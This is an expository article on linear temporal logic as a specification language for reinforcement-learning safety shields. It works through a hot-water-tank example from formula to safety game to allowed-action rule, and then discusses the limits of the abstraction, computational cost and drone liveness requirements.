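# Linear temporal logic as a specification language for safety shields, and what it cannot express

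## Background: formulas about time, and the paths they describe

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements about the order of events, for example that a pump never runs dry or that every request eventually gets an answer. It entered computer science in 1977, when Amir Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* proposed using temporal logic to prove programs correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) used LTL to build safety shields for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A safety shield is a program that stands between the agent and its environment and blocks actions that could lead to a forbidden outcome. A designer can give such a shield only the requirements that LTL can express.

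### An agent, its labels and its traces

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a drone that has to deliver a package across a city, drawn as a grid of cells. The state is the cell the drone is in, and the actions are the four compass directions. A wind blows from the southwest. If the drone heads north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind carries it diagonally into cell 5B, where there is a building.

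The standard model of such a situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, including a starting state, a set of actions, and, for every state and action, a fixed probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Most versions also include the rewards. The agent then aims to maximize its expected return, where the return is the sum *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less.

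A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Alshiekh and colleagues let it depend only on the current state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, under which a policy can depend on the whole history and choose at random. The wider definition suits temporal requirements better, because whether an action is acceptable may depend on what happened ten steps earlier.

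States usually contain far more detail than a safety rule needs, so a designer picks a few atomic propositions, which are statements about the current moment that are either true or false, such as "the valve is open" or "the drone has hit a building". Each state's label is the set of atomic propositions that are true in it. A path is an infinite sequence that alternates between states and actions, and its trace is the sequence of its states' labels, without the actions. If "the drone has hit a building" is the only proposition, a straight flight and a long detour produce the same trace as long as the drone hits no building on either. If a rule has to refer to the agent's actions, the designer can include them in the labels too, as Alshiekh and colleagues do with the outputs of their systems.

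Real programs and flights end. The usual convention, which *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) also adopts, is to repeat the last state forever, so that every path is infinite and one set of definitions covers them all.

### Programs that never halt

The theory of program correctness available to Pnueli in the 1970s dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. Such a program was correct if its final output was correct. But an operating system runs for as long as the machine does, and Pnueli observed that for programs of this kind, halting is "rather an abnormal situation". Their correctness has to be defined by how they behave while running.

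Pnueli reduced the notions of correctness then in use to two, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a condition holds in every state of every execution. Examples are freedom from division by zero and mutual exclusion, the requirement that two programs never use a shared resource at the same time. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another must follow at some point. For example, if a user program requests a resource, the system will eventually grant it.

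Pnueli counted the time variables in each of these notions to see how much machinery it needs. An invariance needs one ("at every time *t*, the condition holds"). An eventuality needs two ("for every time *t*₁ at which the request is present there is a time *t*₂, no earlier, at which the system grants it"). Pnueli thought it took four to require that user B not get a resource before user A, who asked first. He deliberately left aside quantitative questions, such as whether the answer comes within ten milliseconds or within ten seconds. His earlier work with Nissim Francez had put an explicit clock into the formulas. A clock can express any dependence on time, and Pnueli was concerned that so strong a device might hide which features of time a proof really uses.

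Pnueli took a weaker logic from the tense logic of philosophers, with two operators: F for "at some time from now on" and G for "at all times from now on". This logic can express the order of events but not how much time passes between them. It applies to any "discrete system", which Pnueli defines as a set of states, a starting state and a relation that fixes which state may follow which. The paper's examples include programs that drive robots, and even biological systems. The only condition is that the system changes in steps, as a learning agent in an MDP does.

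### The four operators on one trace

Two more operators, "next" and "until", stand beside the original pair in Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, and the four together make up LTL as shield designers use it. In the compact grammar of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, a formula φ has one of these forms:

φ ::= true | *p* | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here *p* is any atomic proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The other Boolean connectives, "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), follow from these in the ordinary way. Take a trace *b*₀*b*₁*b*₂…, where *b*ᵢ is the label at step *i*. Truth at a step works as follows:

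- *p* is true at step *i* if *p* belongs to the label *b*ᵢ.
- X φ ("next") is true at step *i* if φ is true at step *i* + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at step *i* if ψ is true at some step *j* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*.
- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ: φ is true at step *i* or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ: φ is true at step *i* and at every later step.

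A formula is true of a trace if it is true at step 0. The present counts as part of the future, so G φ requires φ now as well as later. φ U ψ requires that ψ eventually holds.

Suppose a system has two atomic propositions, *r* for "a request arrives" and *g* for "the system grants a request". In one run, requests arrive at steps 1 and 4, grants follow at steps 3 and 5, and neither occurs after step 5. The table gives the truth value of several formulas at each step.

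| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| *g* | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| X *g* | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| F *g* | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| *r* → X *g* | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *r* → F *g* | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (¬*g*) U *r* | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

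We evaluate a formula from the inside out, as Alshiekh and colleagues do in their small example, G(*r* ∨ X *g*). The formula G(*r* → X *g*), "a grant follows every request at the next step", is false of the trace because its inner part fails at step 1, where a request arrives and no grant comes at step 2. One failure is enough to make a G-formula false. G(*r* → F *g*), "a grant follows every request at some point", is true because its inner part holds at every step. The formula (¬*g*) U *r*, "no grant until the first request", has no G in front, so it is true of the trace if it holds at step 0, which it does. It fails at step 2, where the next request is two steps away and a grant comes in between, but that doesn't affect the result.

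The operators can also be nested. G F *g* means that at every step there is a grant at that step or later, so grants never stop. It is false here because F *g* is false from step 6 onwards.

### From one path to all paths

These definitions refer to a single trace, and G ranges over its later moments, not over the different futures that might branch off from the present. The symbol's history makes the two easy to confuse. Manna and Pnueli introduce "always" as a special case of the necessity operator of modal logic, which ranges over every state reachable from the current one. They then restrict the states to a single line, where the only reachable states are the later ones.

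The phrase "on all paths" applies when a formula describes a whole system. A system satisfies φ if φ is true of the trace of every path the system can take. Manna and Pnueli state this for the computations of a program, and Alshiekh and colleagues for a reactive system, which answers inputs with outputs. Pnueli's 1977 appendix already states the condition in terms of sets, where the set of all the system's executions must lie inside the set of all sequences of which the formula is true. An algorithm can decide this for systems with finitely many states.

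Because a formula must hold on all paths, a system can fail to satisfy both a formula and its negation. If some runs contain a grant and others contain none, the system satisfies neither F *g* nor ¬F *g*. In an MDP, "all paths" includes even very improbable ones. If the wind pushes the drone off course with probability one half at every move, the chance that it never does so during an endless flight is zero. A path on which it never does so is still a path of the model, however, so the model does not satisfy "the wind eventually pushes the drone off course".

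Whether a system satisfies a formula depends on which paths count as its runs. Manna and Pnueli discuss two processes that share a resource, each of which repeatedly takes and releases it. The programs allow a run in which the first process repeats this cycle forever while the second waits, so the formula stating that the second process eventually gets the resource is false on that run. Manna and Pnueli admit only fair runs, which exclude any run in which a process could move infinitely often but moves only finitely many times. Under this restriction, the same programs satisfy the same formula.

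A short general result lies behind this. Write Traces(*S*) for the set of traces of a system *S*, and *L*(φ) for the set of all traces of which φ is true. By definition, *S* satisfies φ exactly when Traces(*S*) ⊆ *L*(φ). Two statements follow for any systems *S* and *T* and any LTL formula φ:

1. If every trace of *T* is also a trace of *S*, and *S* satisfies φ, then *T* satisfies φ.
2. If *S* and *T* have the same traces, they satisfy the same formulas.

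For the first, Traces(*T*) ⊆ Traces(*S*) by assumption and Traces(*S*) ⊆ *L*(φ) because *S* satisfies φ, so Traces(*T*) ⊆ *L*(φ). The second follows from applying the first in both directions.

The first half of the result is useful for restricting an agent. A policy picks some actions and leaves others unused, so it removes traces from the MDP and adds none. Any formula that the unrestricted MDP satisfies therefore still holds under the policy, provided the remaining traces are complete and infinite. A restriction that leaves the agent in a state with no permitted action cuts a trace short rather than removing it, so it does not meet this condition. A restriction that removes every trace leaves an empty system, which satisfies every formula but is useless.

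An LTL formula cannot express how likely a path is. If the probability that the wind diverts the drone changes from one half to one in a thousand, the possible traces stay the same, so no LTL formula can be true of one model and false of the other. Any probability requirement has to be added outside the formula. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, for instance, require that the traces that satisfy φ have a total probability of at least λ.

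LTL cannot express some requirements for a reason unrelated to probability. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses one such requirement, that no information may flow from one variable to another. Suppose a program has a secret bit *x* and a public bit *y*, with four possible runs, one for each combination of values. An observer who sees *y* learns nothing about *x*. If the two runs on which the bits differ are removed, the observer can infer *x* from *y*, even though both remaining runs were possible before. The requirement now fails only because traces were removed, which by the first statement above cannot happen with an LTL formula. Whether a run leaks information depends on which other runs were possible, and checking one trace at a time cannot show this. Some other logics can quantify over paths inside a formula, but LTL cannot.

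### What a device that sees only the past can enforce

Shields depend on the distinction between two kinds of requirement that LTL can express, safety and liveness. Leslie Lamport described them informally in 1977: a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider later defined both precisely.

A requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch that no continuation can make acceptable. G(*r* → X *g*) is an example. In the run in the table, steps 0 to 2 form a bad prefix because a request came and no grant followed at the next step, and nothing from step 3 onwards can change that.

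A requirement is a liveness property if every finite stretch has some continuation that makes the whole trace acceptable. The formula G(*r* → F *g*) is a liveness property because a grant at the next step would answer all outstanding requests, however many there are and however long they have waited. Only an infinite trace as a whole can violate this formula, so there is no moment at which an observer could point to a violation.

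Many requirements combine safety and liveness. The formula (¬*g*) U *r* forbids a grant before the first request, which is a safety property, and requires that a request eventually come, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on single traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "A grant follows every request within two steps" is G(*r* → (X *g* ∨ X X *g*)), and it is a safety property because two steps without a grant after a request are enough to show a violation. For the same reason, Könighofer and colleagues can list "the UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes" among safety properties, although it sounds like a goal. Pnueli built the logic without a clock, so the formula counts steps, and the designer of the model decides how many minutes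 a step lasts.

The distinction determines what a monitor can enforce. Schneider considered mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor observes only the steps so far, not later steps or what the program might have done instead, so it must evaluate each run separately. It cannot allow a forbidden sequence of steps that later steps might make up for, because the program might end before then. If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Every violation of a rule that can be enforced under these conditions therefore has a bad prefix, which makes the rule a safety property. With G(*r* → F *g*), no finite number of steps establishes a violation, so a monitor that intervenes may stop a run that would have satisfied the formula.

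The converse of Schneider's result does not hold, because there are safety properties that no such monitor can enforce. A monitor may be able to recognise a bad prefix but not prevent it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The rule "never go over the edge" is a safety property, but a monitor that waits until the last permissible moment, when the front wheels are at the edge and the car is at full speed, cannot stop the car in time. The braking has to start long before the violation, and working out when to start requires some knowledge of how cars move.

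A shield is a monitor that restricts an agent to safe actions. Before the agent starts, the designers use a safety formula and a coarse model of the environment to compute which actions leave the agent able to stay safe whatever the environment does next. While the agent runs, the shield either gives it a list of these actions to choose from or lets it choose freely and replaces a bad choice with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues also require minimum interference, which means that the shield may forbid an action only if safety could not otherwise be guaranteed, and must leave all other choices to the agent and its rewards. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that checking one action at a time is enough to keep the agent out of bad states for good, provided that it starts in a safe state. This guarantee depends on the model,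 and Könighofer and colleagues warn that the shield cannot protect the agent against dangers the model leaves out.

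## A water tank: how a formula becomes a shield

Shields were first proposed for computer hardware. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) considered circuits that engineers cannot prove correct because the circuit is too complicated or its supplier keeps the inner workings secret. They proposed leaving the circuit unchanged and attaching a small second circuit, the shield. The shield reads the first circuit's inputs and outputs at every step and changes an output only when that output would lead to a breach of one of a few critical rules.

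Their main example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may use car sensors, the time of day and the weather, but only three rules are critical. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. The last rule depends on the previous step, so the shield needs memory. Bloem and colleagues provide this with a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads a trace and leaves its safe states exactly when the trace breaks the rules. Three safe states are enough here: highway green, farm road green, and both red. If a rare bug makes the controller switch green directly from the farm road to the highway, that output would take the automaton to its error state, so the shield outputs a permitted combination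 instead.

Unlike Schneider's monitors, this shield cannot stop the system it watches or delay its outputs, because a traffic light has to show something at every step. If the farm road has green and the controller outputs green for both roads, the shield can keep the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it cannot determine which the controller should have output. It therefore tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. It may depart from the controller's outputs for at most *k* steps in a row. The design assumes that violations are rare, so if the controller errs again during those steps, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its changes small.

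A learning agent breaks that assumption, because it learns by trying actions that may turn out badly. Alshiekh and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2015 shields, dropped the recovery period and gave the shield a model of the environment. They also let the shield act before the agent chooses, as well as after. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) regard the two designs as fundamentally different, because the 2015 shield overwrites a system's outputs while a shield for learning blocks the agent's inputs to a system.

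### The tank and its formula

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent controls the inflow valve and picks one of two actions every second, open or close. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and while it is closed, none. Between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out, whatever the agent does. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the level in a way the designers do not know, so the agent has to learn how to save energy. The designers do know what must never happen. The tank must not run dry or overflow, and to limit wear the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In LTL, these requirements are a conjunction of four parts:

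- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → (X X close ∧ X X X close))
- G((close ∧ X open) → (X X open ∧ X X X open))

The third part applies when the agent closes the valve. If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that, for three closed steps in all. The last part is the same rule for opening. The formula contains neither F nor U, and any violation can be detected at a definite step, so it is a safety property.

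LTL does no arithmetic. It treats "level > 0" as an atomic proposition, and the level is compared with zero outside the logic, when the labels are assigned. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) describes this as the main drawback of earlier shields and allows numerical conditions in the formula, which it then translates into ordinary LTL. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues label the level as below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, or above 99 litres. The safe band is therefore 1 to 99 litres, slightly narrower than the range stated in the formula.

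An algorithm can translate the formula into a safety automaton, whose states record only the parts of the past that matter for future violations. The two parts of the formula about the level need no memory, since a single reading outside the band is a violation. For the valve, the automaton has to record the current setting (open or closed) and how many more steps it must last (two, one or none), which makes six combinations. Suppose the valve has been closed for a long time and the agent opens it. The automaton moves to "open, two more steps to go", then after another open step to "open, one more step to go", and then to "open, free to change". If the agent closes the valve before then, the automaton enters its error state and never leaves it.

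### A model of the water

The agent has to act well before a violation, as with the car and the cliff, but the formula doesn't describe how the water level changes. Without that description, the level could jump from 50 litres to 100 between one reading and the next, whatever the valve does, and no agent could guarantee G(level < 100).

Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add an abstraction, a coarse finite model of the environment. It is another safety automaton, and it reads the same pairs of label and action as the automaton for the formula. It must stay in its safe states on every trace that the real MDP can produce, but it may also allow traces that never occur. It contains no probabilities, so a designer who knows the limits of the inflow can write it down without knowing how often each amount occurs.

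Waga and colleagues model the same tank in whole litres, so the construction can be followed by hand. Each second, if the valve is open, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres, because 1 or 2 litres come in and 0 or 1 go out. If the valve is closed, the level stays the same or falls by 1. Rounding the true level down to whole litres fits these rules, since a net gain of at most 2 litres never raises the rounded level by more than 2, and a loss of at most 1 never lowers it by more than 1. The label is now the level itself, and the safe readings are 1 to 99. After a reading of 50 and the action open, the water automaton is in a state that allows only 50, 51 or 52 as the next reading. A reading of 70 takes it out of its safe states permanently.

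### The game between the agent and the water

The two automata together define a safety game, a two-player game in which the agent tries to stay in safe states whatever the environment does. A state *g* of the game is a pair (*q*, *q*ₘ), where *q* is the state of the formula's automaton and *q*ₘ is the state of the water automaton. In each round, the environment shows a label *l*, the agent responds with an action *a*, and both automata read the pair (*l*, *a*). The game then moves to the state δ(*g*, *l*, *a*), where δ is its transition function.

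Treating the water as an opponent covers every sequence of inflows and outflows, including the worst. This replaces the MDP's probabilities with free choice by the environment, so an inflow of 2 litres that happens once a year counts as much as one that happens every second.

Alshiekh and colleagues report a game with 602 states for their version of the tank. Six valve situations combined with a hundred water situations would account for 600 of them. Of the other two, one stands for all states in which the trace has broken the formula. The other, which they call the paradise state, stands for all states in which the water has done something that the abstraction excludes.

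### Working backwards from the flood

The winning region *W* is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does. An algorithm finds *W* by computing all the other states first. It starts with the unsafe states, then repeatedly adds every state in which the environment can respond to any action of the agent with a move into the set, until there are no more to add. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) gives the computation for games in which the agent owns some states and the environment owns the others. An environment state joins the set if at least one of its successors is in it, and an agent state joins only if all its successors are. Könighofer and colleagues note that the running time is linear in the size of the game graph.

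When the tank's level is measured in whole litres, the computation is short enough to do by hand. A position consists of the latest level reading and the state of the valve. The computation starts by marking as unsafe every position with a reading of 0 or 100 and every position in which the agent has broken the three-second rule.

The next positions to join the set are those at level 98 or 99 where the valve is open and must stay open for at least one more step. If the agent leaves the valve open, 2 litres may flow in and none out, which brings the level to 100. Closing it breaks the three-second rule. A position at level 1 is also lost if the valve must stay closed for at least one more step, because a litre may flow out before the agent can open it.

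Another round adds the positions from which the agent may end up in one of these whatever it does. With the valve open and two more steps to go, the positions at 96 and 97 litres are lost, since the next reading may be 98 or 99 with one step still to go. With the valve closed and two more steps to go, the position at 2 litres is lost. The next round adds no positions. At 99 litres with a valve that is free to change, for example, the agent can close it, and the level cannot rise. Only nine positions within the safe band are lost. Alshiekh and colleagues also found that most states of their game are winning and a few are not.

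| Valve situation | Levels at which the agent can still stay safe | Open allowed | Close allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, free to change | 1–99 | up to 93 | from 2 |
| Open, two more steps to go | 1–95 | yes | no |
| Open, one more step to go | 1–97 | yes | no |
| Open, free to change | 1–99 | up to 97 | from 4 |
| Closed, two more steps to go | 3–99 | no | yes |
| Closed, one more step to go | 2–99 | no | yes |

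### The rule for allowed actions

Once the winning region is known, a single line defines the shield:

λ(*g*, *l*) = {*a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*}

The current state of the game is *g*, the label the shield has just read is *l*, and *a* is any action the agent might take. δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) is the state the game would move to, and λ(*g*, *l*) is the set of allowed actions. While the agent runs, the shield only has to check one step ahead, because *W*, which was computed backward, already accounts for all later steps.

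The two main thresholds in the table come from simple arithmetic. Once the agent opens the valve, it must keep it open for three steps, each of which can add 2 litres. From 93 litres, the readings can reach at most 95, 97 and 99 before the agent may close the valve. From 94, they can reach 96, 98 and 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93. Once the agent closes the valve, it must keep it closed for three steps, each of which can lower the level by 1 litre. From 4 litres, the readings can fall to 3, 2 and 1 before the agent may open the valve. From 3, they can fall to 2, 1 and 0, so the shield blocks closing the valve below 4. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds for the shield they computed.

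The calculation works only because the agent can stop the water from falling after its three steps. At 1 litre it can open the valve, and then at least 1 litre flows in to replace the 1 litre that may flow out. If the inflow could fail completely while the valve is open, the water could drop by a litre every second whatever the agent did. The backward computation would then mark every position, working up from level 0, and *W* would be empty, so no shield could give an absolute guarantee. In such a case, Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirement if possible.

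Between 4 and 93 litres, an agent with a valve that is free to change can do as it likes, and the shield has no influence on how it saves energy. Outside that range the shield may leave it only one action. The two ways of installing a shield differ in how they use λ. A pre-shield passes the whole set λ(*g*, *l*) to the agent, which picks one of its members. A post-shield receives the agent's choice *a* and computes

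λ(*g*, *l*, *a*) = *a* if δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*, and otherwise *a*′,

where *a*′ is some action fixed in advance for which δ(*g*, *l*, *a*′) ∈ *W*. At 95 litres with a closed valve, a pre-shield offers only "close". A post-shield lets the agent choose "open" and sends "close" to the valve. Both then update their state with the action that the valve really carried out.

When there are only two actions, the post-shield replaces an unsafe action with the other one. When there are more, the agent can give the post-shield a ranking of the actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. The agent needs no information about the shield, so a post-shield also works with an agent that has finished learning. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have versions that do.

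### What "all future paths" means here

A shield that allowed an action only if the formula held on all paths that could follow it would block every action in every position. Whatever the agent does now, it could later open the valve and close it one second afterwards, which breaks the three-second rule. It could also open the valve and never close it, and a steady inflow of 2 litres would flood the tank. Könighofer and colleagues' summary that the shield considers "all possible future behaviors" in analysing an action is easy to misread as describing this test.

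Requiring only that there be at least one good path is far too permissive. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 99 litres. If exactly 1 litre comes in and 1 litre goes out every second from then on, the level stays at 99 and the formula holds. The model includes that path, but the agent cannot make it happen because it does not control the flows.

The rule allows an action if, afterwards, the agent still has a strategy that keeps the tank safe however the water flows. A strategy is a plan that can respond to each new reading. The tank needs such a plan because no timetable of openings and closings fixed in advance would be safe. If the timetable opens the valve infinitely often, the tank could gain 2 litres at every open step and lose none at the closed ones, until it floods. If the timetable stops opening the valve at some point, a steady outflow eventually empties the tank.

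When the shield removes the forbidden actions at this step and every later one, the formula is true on all remaining paths, provided the water behaves as the model allows. The phrase "on all paths" is wrong if it refers to every path that could follow a single action without the shield.

The LTL formula does not express "the agent has a strategy". Its four parts describe acceptable traces, and the game adds the division between a player who wants to stay safe and an opponent who may do anything. Some other logics can express this division in the formula itself. As *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) explains, alternating-time temporal logic replaces the quantifiers "on all paths" and "on some path" with an operator ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩, read as "the group *A* has a collective strategy to enforce". In that notation, the tank's shield checks whether ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ φ holds after an action.

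Current tools have adopted this approach. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that computes shields and connects them to standard learning software. Users who want a worst-case guarantee can replace chance with an adversary. They then write the requirement in a probabilistic relative of alternating-time logic and name in the formula the group of players whose actions the shield guards. All other players act as opponents.

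### Why the tank stays safe

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two things about their shields: that they are correct, and that they interfere as little as possible.

The proof of correctness assumes that the starting state lies in *W* and follows the game step by step. By the definition of *W*, whatever label the environment shows, the agent has at least one action that leads to another state in *W*. The shield's list of allowed actions is therefore never empty, and every path continues forever. Every action on the list leads into *W*, so the next state is also in *W*, whichever action the agent picks, and the same argument applies again. The game therefore never reaches the error state as long as the water's behavior stays within the abstraction. Because the formula is a safety property, a trace that never shows a violation satisfies it.

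The argument holds however the agent chooses its actions, even if the agent is untrained, badly trained or picking at random. The argument also uses no probabilities, so the same shield works for every MDP that the abstraction covers, however likely the larger inflows are.

To prove minimum interference, Alshiekh and colleagues have to show that a shield that allowed more actions would sometimes fail. Suppose the shield blocks an action *a* after some history. Then *a* leads out of *W*, so the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps, using moves that the abstraction allows. Now consider a second environment that picks each move uniformly at random from those the abstraction allows. It conforms to the abstraction and could have produced the history so far. Whatever the agent does after *a*, this random environment has some chance of making the moves that lead to a violation.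 A shield that must prevent violations in every environment that conforms to the abstraction therefore has to block *a*.

The shield stops the agent from opening the valve at 94 litres because three rises of 2 litres in a row would flood the tank. If the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres with equal probability, the chance of this is 1 in 27. In the random tank of Waga and colleagues, inflow and outflow each take their higher value half the time, so a rise of 2 litres has probability one quarter and the chance of a flood is 1 in 64. Otherwise the agent can close the valve in time, so in that tank the shield blocks an action that would do no harm in 63 cases out of 64. A designer who would accept a risk of 1 in 64 needs another kind of shield.

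How much the shield has to block also depends on the abstraction. If the designers know only that the inflow is at most 3 litres per second, three open steps can add 9 litres, so the shield has to block opening above 90 litres. If the real pump never delivers more than 2 litres per second, the ban at 91, 92 and 93 litres is unnecessary, but the shield still enforces it because its model contains only the higher bound. A more precise model gives the agent more freedom but is also more likely to be wrong.

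### When the water leaves the model

The safe states of the game include some that look odd. Alshiekh and colleagues define them as

*F*ᵍ = (*F* × *Q*ₘ) ∪ (*Q* × (*Q*ₘ \ *F*ₘ)).

*Q* and *Q*ₘ are the sets of states of the formula's automaton and the water automaton, and *F* and *F*ₘ are their sets of safe states. The part before the union sign contains the states in which the formula has not been violated, and the part after it contains all states in which the water automaton has left its safe states, whether or not the formula has been violated. So if the water behaves in a way the abstraction excludes, the agent wins the game even if the tank is overflowing.

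Without this clause the agent could never win, because in each round the environment can show any label, including a reading of 100 litres immediately after one of 50. The abstraction is meant to rule out such jumps, and a game of this kind can rule out a move only by making the player who makes it lose. With the clause, the shield must ensure that if the environment conforms to the abstraction, the trace satisfies the formula.

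The guarantee holds only if the assumptions behind it do. Suppose the designers assumed an inflow of at most 2 litres per second, but the real pump sometimes delivers 3. The shield allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank may have received 9 more. The proof of correctness is still valid, but it covers only inflows of up to 2 litres per second.

After the bad step, a shield built exactly to this definition stops filtering actions altogether. Once the water automaton has left its safe states, the game is in the paradise state, which belongs to *W*, and every action from there leads back to it. The set λ(*g*, *l*) therefore contains all actions. A single unexpected reading is enough to cause this, such as 53 after 50, even though 53 litres is a harmless level. From then on, the shield would let the agent open the valve at 99 litres or switch it every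 second. The shields of Bloem and colleagues are similar. They may rely on rules that the circuit is known to obey, and if the circuit breaks one, the shield may behave arbitrarily. Bloem and colleagues use this freedom to make the shield smaller.

An engineer can add a response to this failure in either construction. The step into the paradise state is easy to detect and proves that the model is wrong, so it could trigger an alarm or a switch to manual control. Könighofer and colleagues advise defining a fallback for any state outside the winning region, such as braking or landing for a drone. The tool of Pranger and Könighofer looks up the current state at every step. If no action meets the safety requirement, it allows the actions with the lowest risk. A tank shield of this type would treat the reading of 53 as an ordinary level and continue blocking. Its safety would be unproven too,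 since its risk figures come from the same faulty model, but it would still keep the agent from opening the valve at 99 litres.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (2025) names the fixed abstraction, which designers assume to be correct, as a key limitation of existing shields. The shield by Waga and colleagues learns a model from the agent's experience and updates it during training, rather than relying on one given in advance. It allows untried actions because the agent could not explore otherwise. It therefore reduces accidents in training but cannot rule them out.

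### What the construction costs

Building the tank's shield took Alshiekh and colleagues less than a second. But in the worst case, building a shield takes an enormous amount of computation, most of it to translate the formula before the game begins.

*Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) describes the usual two-stage translation for safety formulas. The first stage builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label. For a formula of length *n*, this automaton can have on the order of 2ⁿ states. The game needs a deterministic automaton, because the right next state may depend on labels that the environment has not yet shown. The second stage therefore builds one whose states are sets of the first automaton's states, and there can be 2 to the power 2ⁿ of these sets. For *n* = 5, that is more than four billion.

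No method can avoid this growth for every formula. In *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023) study how hard it is to decide whether an agent has a strategy that makes a formula true whatever the environment does. For full LTL, this problem is complete for doubly exponential time, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in that time. The worst case is the same for safety formulas, but it drops to singly exponential time when the only temporal operators are X and G, as in the tank's formula.

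Safety formulas are nevertheless easier to handle in practice. The standard method for full LTL, described in *Reactive Synthesis* (2018), uses a much more intricate construction to make the automaton deterministic, then solves a game with a more complicated winning condition. Safety formulas require only the construction from sets of states and the backward computation. In *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017) used this simplicity to build a tool for formulas without "until" that clearly outperformed the general LTL tools of the time.

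Once both automata exist, the 2017 construction builds a game with at most as many states as their product and solves it in time proportional to the number of states and transitions. This avoids the exponential step that the 2015 construction needed to track every output the circuit might have been meant to give.

That product can still become large, and for the tank its size depends on the step length. If the agent acted a hundred times per second, the three-second rule would cover 300 steps, and the valve would have 600 situations instead of six. The water would move by hundredths of a litre per step, so the model would need about 10,000 levels instead of a hundred. The game would grow from 600 states to six million. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. Designers therefore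 leave out of the abstraction anything irrelevant to the rule, as Alshiekh and colleagues do with the heater.

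## A drone that must arrive and must always be able to return

The water tank's rules were all safety properties. A delivery drone usually also has two other kinds of requirement: it should eventually reach its target, and it should always be able to return to base. LTL can express the first as F *target*, but a shield cannot enforce it only by blocking moves that make the target unreachable. A shield can enforce the second requirement, even though LTL cannot express it.

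### Flying in circles

F *target* is a liveness property, because however long a drone has wandered, it may still arrive. A shield could handle arrival as the tank's shield handles flooding, by computing the states from which the drone can still reach the target and blocking every action that might lead out of them. This would keep the drone out of dead ends, but the drone could still circle the same block forever. The target would be reachable from every point on that loop, so the shield would never intervene, even though the trace violates F *target*.

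A stricter shield could block every move that is not on a shortest route. The drone would then arrive, but the shield would in effect choose the route, and the agent could not use what it had learned about saving energy. There is no best compromise between these extremes. A shield that allows one lap round the block before the drone must head for the target guarantees arrival. A shield that allows two laps, or a thousand, also guarantees it, and interferes less with each extra lap it allows. But a shield that allowed everything that any of these shields allows would allow endless laps. The tank does not have this problem, because its shield allows every action that belongs to some safe strategy, and the combination is still safe. Minimum interference therefore determines what the tank's shield must block, but not when a drone has to stop circling. Könighofer and colleagues note that any intervention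 to secure arrival may come too early.

### When keeping the target within reach is enough

The permissive shield is enough under certain assumptions. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it reaches its destination. They say it is sufficient to assume that the agent follows an ε-greedy strategy. Such an agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action it rates best, so it eventually tries everything the shield allows.

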